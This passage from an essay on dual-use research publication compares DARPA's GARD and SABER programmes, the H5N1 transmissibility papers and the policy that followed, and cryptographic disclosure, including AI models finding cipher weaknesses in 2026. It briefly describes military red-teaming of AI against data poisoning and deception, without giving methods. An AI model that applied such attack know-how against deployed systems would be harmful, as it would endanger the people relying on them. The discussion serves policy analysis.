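A university can join DARPA's SABER programme as a subcontractor. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that any publication would need DARPA's review and approval, because SABER is not a fundamental research programme.

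DARPA expected that researchers could do a good deal of unclassified work between the field exercises. This work best suits an ordinary campus laboratory. Professors and students with permanent residence may take part, but the university must keep them away from classified work, and DARPA also excludes them from controlled information. Anyone who attends the exercises needs a SECRET clearance. University-affiliated research centres, the kind of separate unit where universities have long done secret work, may join the government's own team.

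DARPA's guide to which parts of SABER are secret is itself controlled unclassified information. The agency sends it only to eligible organisations that submit a cybersecurity assessment, and they must check that a subcontractor's computers meet the rules before sharing it. A professor who wants to know what a student could put in a thesis may therefore need the university to set up approved computers first.

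Companies have won some of the contracts. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin. Kitware (2026), a software company that builds its products on open-source technology, also won one. Academics had also shown interest, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, but the publication terms give many universities a reason not to take part.

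### How a university would judge the two programmes

A university with a rule like Wisconsin's could accept a GARD contract for fundamental research but would have to refuse SABER. Even SABER's unclassified work would break the rule, because an outside party has to approve the papers. It is less clear whether Carnegie Mellon's rule would allow that work, because the rule depends on whether publication must wait more than six months, and DARPA's published answers set no deadline for its review. A university that accepted the work would also lose its export exemption because of the approval requirement, as with the Air Force laser contract.

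The same DARPA office ran GARD and SABER. A university that refused all defence money would have turned down GARD as well as SABER, which illustrates why the source of funding is a weak boundary. The publication test distinguishes them better, because GARD's researchers could report that a defence had failed, whereas DARPA can stop a SABER researcher from reporting that a military drone is unreliable.

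That is a loss to the public, which has an interest in knowing whether armed machines work as intended. But the test gives no reason to think SABER's research is more harmful than GARD's. If the red team finds a fault that would make a robot vehicle swerve towards soldiers, the work may save lives. Publishing the fault before engineers have repaired every vehicle could put soldiers at risk. A university that refuses the contract protects its researchers' independence, but somebody else still has to do the testing.

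### Whether open work can prepare secret work

The publication test applies to one contract at a time, so it can miss a sponsor that funds open research first and a closed application later. Such a sponsor would benefit from academic talent and public criticism in the early stages and withhold only the final results. Every university in the open stage could truthfully say it accepted no restrictions.

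GARD's results reached the military. At an online event in March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the programme, said the agency had given the open tools to the Pentagon's AI office as well as the public (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). The AI office could then customise them for military needs, as it did with HEART.

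The link to SABER is less direct. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, presented the programme to possible applicants in March 2025. His slides, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), include the toolbox that GARD had extended among examples of existing technology, though he considered current tools inadequate for testing in the field. His diagram of the programme marks two "tear lines", one for controlled and one for classified information, and includes a continuing supply of new techniques from research partners. In its solicitation, DARPA expects applicants to use all relevant earlier research.

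DARPA seems to have had a sequel to GARD in mind by January 2022, when GARD still had about two years to run. That month, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* reported that a related programme would address the military more specifically. The article does not name the programme, and it may not have been SABER, which came three years later.

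The documents show that a military sponsor can use an open programme for its own purposes without restricting any papers. They don't prove that DARPA designed GARD as the first stage of SABER. GARD mainly developed defences, while SABER looks for weaknesses and excludes defence. SABER could also have used the same tools if a charity had funded them.

The two stages could also have run at the same time. Under the GARD solicitation, a university could do fundamental research as a subcontractor to a company whose own part was restricted, if the company explained why the university's part qualified as fundamental. The university would then publish freely, although other parts of the project were closed. DARPA ruled this out in SABER by requiring everyone to get approval to publish. A university that wants to avoid contributing to secret work would therefore have to ask about the whole project,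 including what the main contractor plans to do with the results.

### Testing the case for shared defences

Draper defended GARD's openness by arguing that attackers can choose civilian targets. An enemy could paralyse a city by making self-driving cars crash, without attacking a military base. Countries also buy software from one another, so safe American programs would achieve little if they had to work with unsafe Canadian ones. Draper hoped that developers everywhere would build on the same toolbox, so that a new defence could reach all of them quickly. He compared this to cryptography, where researchers improve a system by letting anybody try to break it.

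GARD's restriction to published attacks strengthens this argument, because capable attackers could already find them in the literature. But the toolbox collects standard attacks in a convenient form, which may help less skilled people. Shevlane and Dafoe's remaining questions are whether a fix exists and whether enough defenders adopt it.

DARPA planned to measure the first of these by how much of the lost accuracy a defence restored:

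*Restored share = (accuracy under attack with the defence − accuracy under attack without it) ÷ (accuracy with no attack − accuracy under attack without the defence)*

Suppose a model normally classifies 90 per cent of images correctly, but only 10 per cent under attack. A defence that raises this to 66 per cent restores 56 of the 80 lost percentage points, or 0.7 of the loss. DARPA wanted image defences to exceed 0.7 in GARD's second phase and 0.95 in the last. In this example, exceeding 0.95 would mean classifying more than 86 per cent of images correctly under attack.

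Turek said in 2024 that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences, but gave no score. Draper was cautious about how long any defence would last, and said the field had no measure comparable to the length of an encryption key, which roughly indicates how much security it provides. This weakens his comparison with cryptography. The SABER solicitation still cited research on the "brittleness" of AI models in 2025, so six years of largely open work had not solved the problem.

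Adoption was uncertain too. Draper thought technology companies had done little to defend their AI against attacks because most of it, such as film recommendation, was not critical to safety. He expected IBM and Two Six Technologies to maintain the tools after DARPA's funding ended in 2024. On this evidence, sharing was probably worthwhile, since it added little to what attackers knew and gave defenders better tests and partial protection to build on.

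Draper's argument also assumes that defending an AI system is good. That is true of a car's brakes but less clear for the surveillance technologies that Kalluri and colleagues traced, because a camera that is harder to deceive helps whoever operates it, including a government that watches its critics. Draper considered where to use AI that works properly a separate question for policymakers, and GARD did not address it.

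Foreign armed forces can also use the open tools, so an opponent could make its drones harder to deceive with software that American taxpayers helped to fund. DARPA told SABER applicants that the programme covered ways of attacking hostile AI-enabled drones, so the agency may now be paying to defeat defences that it once helped to spread. Draper's examples were self-driving cars, trains and allies' software, where almost everyone wants the defences to work, but in a war each side would want the other's defences to fail.

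## The 2011–2012 bird flu papers

By 2011 two teams of civilian virologists had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a civilian agency, funded both studies. No sponsor had asked for secrecy, so even Wisconsin's strict publication rule gave no reason to object. Many experts still thought the papers were too dangerous to publish in full.

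H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it have died, according to World Health Organization figures cited in Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. A strain that kept this death rate and spread like seasonal flu would be catastrophic.

### From submission to publication

Fouchier announced his findings at an influenza conference in Malta in September 2011. His team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's submitted one to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts that autumn.

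In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It considered the findings important because scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board wanted to warn the world about a possible pandemic without helping anyone cause one.

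In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment so that governments and the public could debate it. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the voluntary moratorium lasted until January 2013.

Fouchier and Kawaoka attended a WHO meeting of experts in Geneva in February 2012. The experts accepted that somebody could misuse the results, but they favoured full publication because H5N1 might cause a pandemic naturally. They also thought redaction was unworkable.

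The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors, and considered a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the spread of H5N1. The members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The US health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

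The manuscripts had probably changed little. Charatsis infers that the authors mainly removed some terms and said more about the value of the work. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that *Science* gave Fouchier extra space to discuss the public health benefits, and that his revised paper made clear the airborne viruses had not been lethal to the animals. Kawaoka told *Scientific American*, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the board now understood those benefits better. Outsiders could not fully check the board's reasons, since some of its evidence was secret or unpublished.

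### Why redaction failed

Under the December advice, each paper would have two versions. Most readers would get only the conclusions, while flu researchers and health officials would also get the details, which they might need to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. But nobody had a lawful, working system for giving the full version only to those researchers and officials.

In March the board called for such a system and acknowledged that many of the obstacles were legal. The practical obstacles included deciding whether a veterinary laboratory in a country with H5N1 outbreaks could see the details, and what to do if a recipient passed them on. The experts in Geneva had discussed a similar scheme but expected it to need much more time and consultation. A redacted paper in early 2012 would therefore have kept the details from defenders as well as attackers.

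The US government also had little power to impose redaction. The board could only advise, and Directive 189 generally lets agencies control fundamental research only by classifying it. Classification would have shut out most of the foreign health officials who needed the details, and Fouchier's team worked in the Netherlands. Many people who had handled the manuscripts or heard the results had no security clearance.

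Withholding the details could also have caused diplomatic problems. Countries prepare for pandemics partly by sharing information about the viruses they find. Most of the board feared that they would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be keeping useful findings to itself.

The majority still thought some results should not be published openly. It told Fouchier not to add information that would let someone build an H5N1 virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. It also expected other laboratories to produce results soon that only selected researchers and officials should see. According to CTV News, board member Michael Osterholm already had a candidate in mind for the next review. The board had approved the two papers but had not solved the problem that led it to recommend redaction.

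### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government used export controls, a legal power that American officials had not used. The EU's dual-use regulation controls H5N1 and the technology for producing it. Dutch officials told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to a journal in the United States. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later, with no conditions. He then challenged the requirement in court.

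Fouchier relied on two exemptions. The first covers basic scientific research, which the regulation defines as work to gain fundamental knowledge that is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier said he wanted to understand how flu viruses become airborne. The second covers information already in the public domain, and he argued that his team had only applied published methods and knowledge systematically.

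The Dutch foreign ministry replied that the project's general aim might be fundamental, but its individual experiments had practical goals. The ministry also treated the novelty of the results as a reason to control the work. It argued that known methods can produce new results, and that the journals would hardly have accepted the papers if the results had not been new.

In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem agreed with the ministry. It interpreted the exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists mainly to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The court found that showing how to make the virus spread between mammals was a practical goal, and that the team's choices had led to entirely new results even though its methods were familiar. The judges accepted that licensing could delay publication and harm science, but gave priority to security. Fouchier objected that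 no other EU country would have required a licence, but the judges dismissed this as hypothetical.

Fouchier appealed, and in July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem court's decision without settling the main question. It held that the Haarlem court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had received an unconditional licence and a ruling could not improve his position. The Haarlem judges' reasoning remains the most detailed judicial discussion of the exemption in this dispute, but it has no legal force.

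The European exemption, unlike the American one, depends on the purpose of the research, so freedom to publish did not help Fouchier. The EU approach is also partly based on hazard, because officials start from a list of dangerous pathogens.

Export law is still an awkward way to control publication. A licence normally allows a shipment to a known recipient, whereas anyone can read a published paper. Charatsis asks whether the author or the editor is the exporter, and whether an editor who sends the manuscript to reviewers in other countries needs further licences. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 manuscripts a year with information on listed pathogens. Officials would have to examine all of them to find the few that raise concerns.

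Charatsis suggests that the real purpose may have been to hold the paper back while officials assessed it and to make the researchers aware of its possible misuse. The three days between application and approval do not rule this out, since Fouchier had announced the results seven months earlier.

### What the NSABB disagreed about

Voters split on Fouchier's paper because they had different estimates of how much attackers and defenders would gain from it. Shevlane and Dafoe later recommended comparing these two gains.

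| | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the paper soon? | No, because the modified viruses did not seem both highly lethal and airborne | Yes, because they seemed airborne and as lethal as the natural strain |
| Would it help surveillance? | It could help experts assess the strains in circulation | Natural strains might evolve differently, and the findings might distract from more important mutations |
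| Could health services use it in time? | It could inform vaccine stockpiles and the choice of vaccine strains | Existing surveillance could not detect a highly contagious strain before it spread |

The minority's last point is particularly strong, because a list of worrying mutations helps only if laboratories collect samples from birds and people, sequence them quickly and act on the results. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to use the paper sooner than a health ministry can. The six members agreed that global cooperation was essential but doubted that the paper would bring its full benefits soon.

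The majority reasonably replied that a paper on a virus that spreads but does not kill leaves an attacker with a difficult problem to solve. Such a paper might still bring a capable group closer to a weapon, and the majority accepted that both papers raised dual-use concerns. But the majority thought the remaining risk was too small or too distant to justify withholding them.

Besides the danger of misuse, a laboratory worker could become infected or a virus could escape, whether or not a journal published the results. The board found that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions, but recommended reviewing the safety rules because altered viruses might need stricter ones. Full publication can add to the risk of accidents by encouraging other laboratories to repeat or extend the work. The board expected further experiments of this type around the world.

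Anthony Fauci, who then headed the NIH's infectious disease institute, defended the research in November 2012. He argued that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory, and that scientists needed such experiments to stay ahead of it. But even if nature is the greater danger, an experiment is worth its risk only if it reduces the danger of a natural pandemic by more than the danger it adds.

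### What became of the promised benefits

In *The Fauci factor*, an essay of October 2026, Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of these experiments, argues that the benefits never came. He points out that a coronavirus, not H5N1, caused the next pandemic, and says virologists have never successfully predicted one. He also complains that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began. The US government commissioned a large assessment only after the controversy, and by his account it mainly covered the risks.

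The arrival of a different virus is good evidence against the broadest claim, that such experiments show which pandemic is coming. It does not test the narrower claim that most of the NSABB accepted, that knowing certain mutations would help experts judge the H5N1 strains already in circulation. A fair test would require finding out whether health agencies changed a vaccine stockpile or responded differently to an outbreak because of the two papers, and whether they could have learned the same from safer research. Wain-Hobson's essay does not include this comparison.

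No known attack or outbreak has come from the papers. This is weak evidence of safety, because the worry was about a rare event with enormous consequences. Fourteen years later, both sides still rely largely on estimates. However, the lack of a clear benefit weakens the argument that redaction would have led to many deaths.

### From manuscripts to projects

The NSABB itself wanted researchers and funders to identify dual-use problems early in a project, rather than begin a review with a finished manuscript. On 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting, the US government issued a policy for reviewing "dual use research of concern", meaning life science research whose results others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The policy covered current and proposed federal projects on H5N1 and other high-risk pathogens and toxins.

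A second policy in September 2014 required research institutions to review such work as well, and NIH (2014) told them to have a system in place within a year. In October 2014 the government also stopped funding selected gain-of-function experiments while it reassessed their risks and benefits. The halt ended in December 2017. By then the White House had recommended that, before funding any project likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, agencies review it. After 2017 a proposal like Fouchier's would have had its main review before the experiments began.

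In May 2024 the White House combined the separate rules. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, describe two categories, dual use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, says that more experiments would need special review, although the policy was narrower than an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter control, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times that the policy deserved an A minus. He regretted that the government would not publish detailed information about the risky projects it reviewed. Early review can therefore reduce openness too, because outsiders may never hear of a proposal that officials reject.

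NIH planned to apply the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that paused federally funded research likely to make pathogens more dangerous and called for a new policy within 120 days, as the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* explains. The new policy took more than 14 months.

NIH meanwhile used a broad definition that, according to University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), covered research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to transmit. According to a Chinese report republished by Huxiu in September 2026, the pause halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so research on it was far from the pandemic threat that had prompted the pause.

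### The rules in late 2026

The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July, replacing the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It prohibits federal funding for some research, whereas the earlier policies mainly required review.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | Possible after an independent body checks that it falls outside the prohibited category |
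| Research involving foreign countries, institutions or people "of concern" | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Possible only after a risk assessment |

To meet the definition of dangerous research, work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or changing which hosts it infects. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson interprets this as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. That is probably right, since both teams made a bird virus able to spread between mammals.

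The second part leaves officials a lot of room for judgement. They must decide how likely and how serious the consequences would have to be and, according to a footnote, weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) expects the broad categories to hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

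Researchers must now assess their own proposals and confirm the result in writing. If a proposal may fall under the policy, a committee at their institution helps them analyse its risks and benefits. Before an agency can fund potentially dangerous work, the independent body examines it, normally within 90 days. Researchers who unexpectedly find themselves doing prohibited work must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they and their institution can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

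Much of this system was not yet working in late 2026, and the prohibition took effect before there was a procedure for deciding which borderline projects could go ahead. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the independent body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage of the policy gives them until January 2027 for implementation guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept a hold on projects NIH had already flagged until the agency's own requirements were ready. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still described the pause as continuing and told researchers to watch for the guidance.

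### What remains for a rule at publication

A publication rule comes too late to prevent a laboratory accident, or to keep an idea secret if the researchers have already presented it, as Fouchier did in Malta. By then they have also spent years on the work and need the paper for their careers. A funder that rejects a proposal avoids these problems but gives up whatever researchers would have learned from the experiment.

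Project review has the opposite weakness, because reviewers have to predict what an experiment will find. A committee reading the proposal for the Australian mousepox experiment might not have foreseen that it would produce a lethal virus. The 2026 policy's duty to stop and report would help there, but the researchers would still have a dangerous result and no clear instructions about publishing it.

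The policy leaves that decision largely to journals. It suggests that they consider special procedures and stricter review for potentially dangerous research, but requires neither. If a journal asks about such work, the authors must describe their precautions and any conditions the funder placed on information.

Journals may also be the first to examine work that project review misses. The funding ban does not cover private research, although institutions that receive federal life science funding must report such projects if they are potentially dangerous. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is also outside the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A paper describing such a design could be hazardous even if nobody has made the agent. A White House group is to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but a researcher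 can publish a design before anyone proposes a laboratory project that would trigger review.

Funders can now address a paper's hazards before the research starts. The policy includes information hazards among the possible harms, and a project's safety plan can include warning journals before submission and limiting what information is shared. If the plan let an agency withhold part of a paper, this would count against the project under the University of Wisconsin's publication test, and the results could lose their exemption from American export controls. A privately funded team with no safety plan and complete freedom to publish would have neither problem.

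## Cryptography from the 1970s to December 2026

The NSABB's members disagreed about how much a paper on a dangerous virus would help people defending against it. Cryptographers have fewer doubts about openness, because they distrust a cipher until outsiders have studied its design and failed to break it.

### Why only the key should be secret

A cipher has a method for scrambling messages and a key, a secret value that selects one of many possible scramblings. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured a full description of the method. An army can quickly replace a lost key, but if its security depends on keeping the method secret, one captured machine may force it to replace all the others.

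Deliberately publishing a cipher's method also lets outsiders test its security. Nobody can prove that the ciphers in everyday use are secure, so confidence in them comes from failed attacks. Failed attacks by many skilled outsiders are much stronger evidence than the designer's own, because people tend to overlook the same mistake twice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore spent ten years choosing ciphers to withstand future quantum computers, while outside cryptographers looked for weaknesses in the candidates, according to the White House's *M 26 15 Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

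Manufacturers who keep a design secret lose this check. The MIFARE Classic chip, used in millions of travel cards, relied on an unpublished cipher from the 1990s. In 2007 and 2008, researchers reconstructed the cipher and found it so weak that they could clone cards with cheap equipment.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cipher designers assume that everyone will know the method. The principle does not settle whether to publish a new attack on a cipher already in use. Publishing it may help eavesdroppers until everyone has replaced the cipher, which can take years.

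### The 1977 letter and voluntary review

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious cryptography in secret. Then the US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed at IBM. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. Their work worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

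In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its cryptography papers and conferences might break the arms export rules, which covered ciphers and related technical data. Meyer wrote as a member of the institute and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied prompting him, and a Senate committee later accepted the denial.

The letter still changed how researchers behaved. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student, so at a conference that October, Hellman presented the work of two doctoral students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, while they stood beside him.

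In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that requiring a licence for scientific papers on cryptography was unconstitutional, because officials would be censoring them in advance. The government kept the rules anyway. That spring it also imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device for which George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had sought a patent. It withdrew the order within weeks, after he and his university protested.

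The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with researchers. He feared that open papers would expose weaknesses in American ciphers and lead foreign governments to adopt stronger ones. The American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, which in February 1981 recommended voluntary pre-publication review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, and the agency would explain any objections as far as secrecy allowed. A committee of five would advise on disputes, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the advice or refuse to take part.

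Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that businesses and citizens increasingly needed encryption to protect data on computers, and that restraints would drive good researchers out of the field and spread to neighbouring parts of mathematics and computer science. He thought the NSA should protect its advantage by staying ahead of everyone else.

The scheme let authors refuse, which avoided the constitutional problem but meant it could not stop a determined author. The agency also had trouble persuading anyone, because fully explaining why a paper was dangerous might reveal what the agency already knew.

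Some researchers sent in papers, and the agency rarely asked for changes. An appendix to the 1982 Corson report treats the dispute as a case of voluntary restraint. The field was then small enough for one agency to read much of its output. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption software by Merkle, who by then worked there. Xerox agreed, but this did not keep the paper private, because a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

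### Daniel Bernstein and source code as speech

Export law remained a stronger tool against software. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing the source code of several ciphers but refused a licence for a disk with the same code, although anyone abroad could type in the code from the book.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had a similar problem with Snuffle, an encryption method he had invented. The State Department told him in 1993 that he needed a licence to publish it, and at first the requirement also covered his paper explaining the method. He sued in 1995. The government argued that source code, the text that programmers write, was a product because a computer could run it. Bernstein replied that programmers also use source code to explain ideas precisely to one another.

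A federal district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996, and an appeal court did so by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to court review. It left open whether a better-designed system might be lawful.

The judges later withdrew that decision so a larger panel could rehear the case, and it never became binding. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules to let people post publicly available encryption code online if they notified officials. A court dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein. He won most of the freedom he wanted, but no court ruled on whether a particular piece of code could be too dangerous to publish.

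### How long secret discoveries stayed exclusive

The history of DES gives some evidence of how long secrecy lasts. By 1974 its designers at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in chosen places and studies how the differences affect the encrypted text. Patterns that appear more often than chance would predict give clues to the key. IBM designed DES to resist this attack, which the NSA also knew about.

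Neither IBM nor the NSA told the public about differential cryptanalysis. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of the Data Encryption Standard, confirmed that his team had known it. He explained that IBM had kept quiet after talks with the NSA because the technique worked against many other ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened the American lead in cryptography.

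The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ also kept discoveries secret. Its mathematicians invented methods equivalent to two foundations of internet security: RSA encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the recipient can read, and Diffie and Hellman's way of agreeing on a key.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Found publicly | Lead | Earlier knowledge disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
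| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years | 1994 |
| RSA encryption | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 1997 |
| Diffie–Hellman key agreement | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | 1997 |

The leads vary too much to give a reliable rule, and they date from a time when few people outside government worked on ciphers. The table also leaves out secrets that nobody has rediscovered or disclosed.

Secrecy put civilians at a disadvantage during those 16 years. Designers who did not know about differential cryptanalysis could not protect their ciphers against it, and Biham and Shamir broke several of these ciphers. The internal tables of DES strengthened it against the attack, but its users could not recognise this, and many critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables. The critics were right that the key was too short. They could judge its length from the published design,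 which did not explain why the tables had been chosen.

### AI attacks that the companies published

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack, produced by its model Claude Mythos Preview, on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. NIST was considering HAWK as a standard, but no deployed system depended on it. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the model recovered working keys for two public HAWK challenges in a few hours on one server. Another team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack the scheme by a different mathematical route.

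ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Publication worked as cryptographers hope, because the weakness came out before anybody relied on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was still choosing its next ciphers.

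Anthropic moved more slowly with its next results, four papers on lattice cryptography. Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions, and hard problems about them underlie two of the new "post-quantum" standards. Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government in November, then published the papers on the 30th. One contains a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anybody uses.

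In an invented example, an old attack takes 2^(*n*/10) steps for a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). At *n* = 1,024, the old attack needs about 2^102 steps and the new one 2^1000. At *n* = 65,536, the new attack is faster, needing 2^4096 steps while the old one needs about 2^6554. The new attack is useless in practice at either size, but its running time grows more slowly, which suggests that the problem has structure an attacker might exploit.

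NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that, according to three researchers who had reviewed the paper, the attack would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Anthropic still lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose regular patterns allow smaller keys, while its other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

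Before publication, the results caused days of rumours that AI had broken modern encryption. Thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* recounts that Elliot Glazer blamed Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the secret for weeks. For a theoretical attack on oversized keys, the delay probably caused more alarm than the paper would have, but the companies also had a more serious secret.

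### The weaknesses announced in December

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called recent discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the agency's instructions, which include finding every use of vulnerable algorithms and planning to replace equipment that cannot be updated. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators should isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately.

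The same day, the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They named no algorithms and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Some early reports linked the NSA's warning to the lattice papers.

OpenAI and Anthropic corrected this in a joint statement on 5 December. Researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet while they were testing unreleased models. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there, and they have no connection with the lattice papers. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, and that the public faces no immediate threat.

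Both companies told the US government before the public and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, the exact discovery dates and the names of the algorithms, and have restricted access to the findings. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and to finish moving critical systems sooner.

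Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already supported the American account. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use but gave no details, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He saw no need to worry about bank accounts and said that post-quantum methods already protected 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The NCSC still advised organisations to finish their highest-priority changes by the start of 2031.

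The companies' statement could mean anything from a theoretical weakness to a working attack. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that the laboratories have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site and its account is second-hand, but if accurate, the account would explain why officials want urgent upgrades without expecting immediate attacks.

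### Whether publishing the method would help

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors make a fairly strong case for withholding the method for now. The fix already exists, so defenders can start installing it without knowing how the attack works. Publishing the method would spare attackers the hardest part of their work.

That advantage may not last long, because two companies made their discoveries separately. Soon after the July attack on HAWK, it was clear that more than one team with a strong AI model could find weaknesses in the same scheme. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) reports that security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters foreign companies would do the research American firms could not. OpenAI and Anthropic cited a similar warning from cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. However, both companies found the weaknesses with unreleased models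 that most rivals lack. Two discoveries at leading laboratories are good evidence that others will follow, but they give little indication of whether that will take months or years.

The announcement itself also helps rivals, who now know that some widely used cryptography has a weakness an AI model can find. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. Defensive measures may also lead outsiders to guess, rightly or wrongly, where to look. On 3 December, for example, Google and Mozilla announced moves away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard, according to thezvi's timeline.

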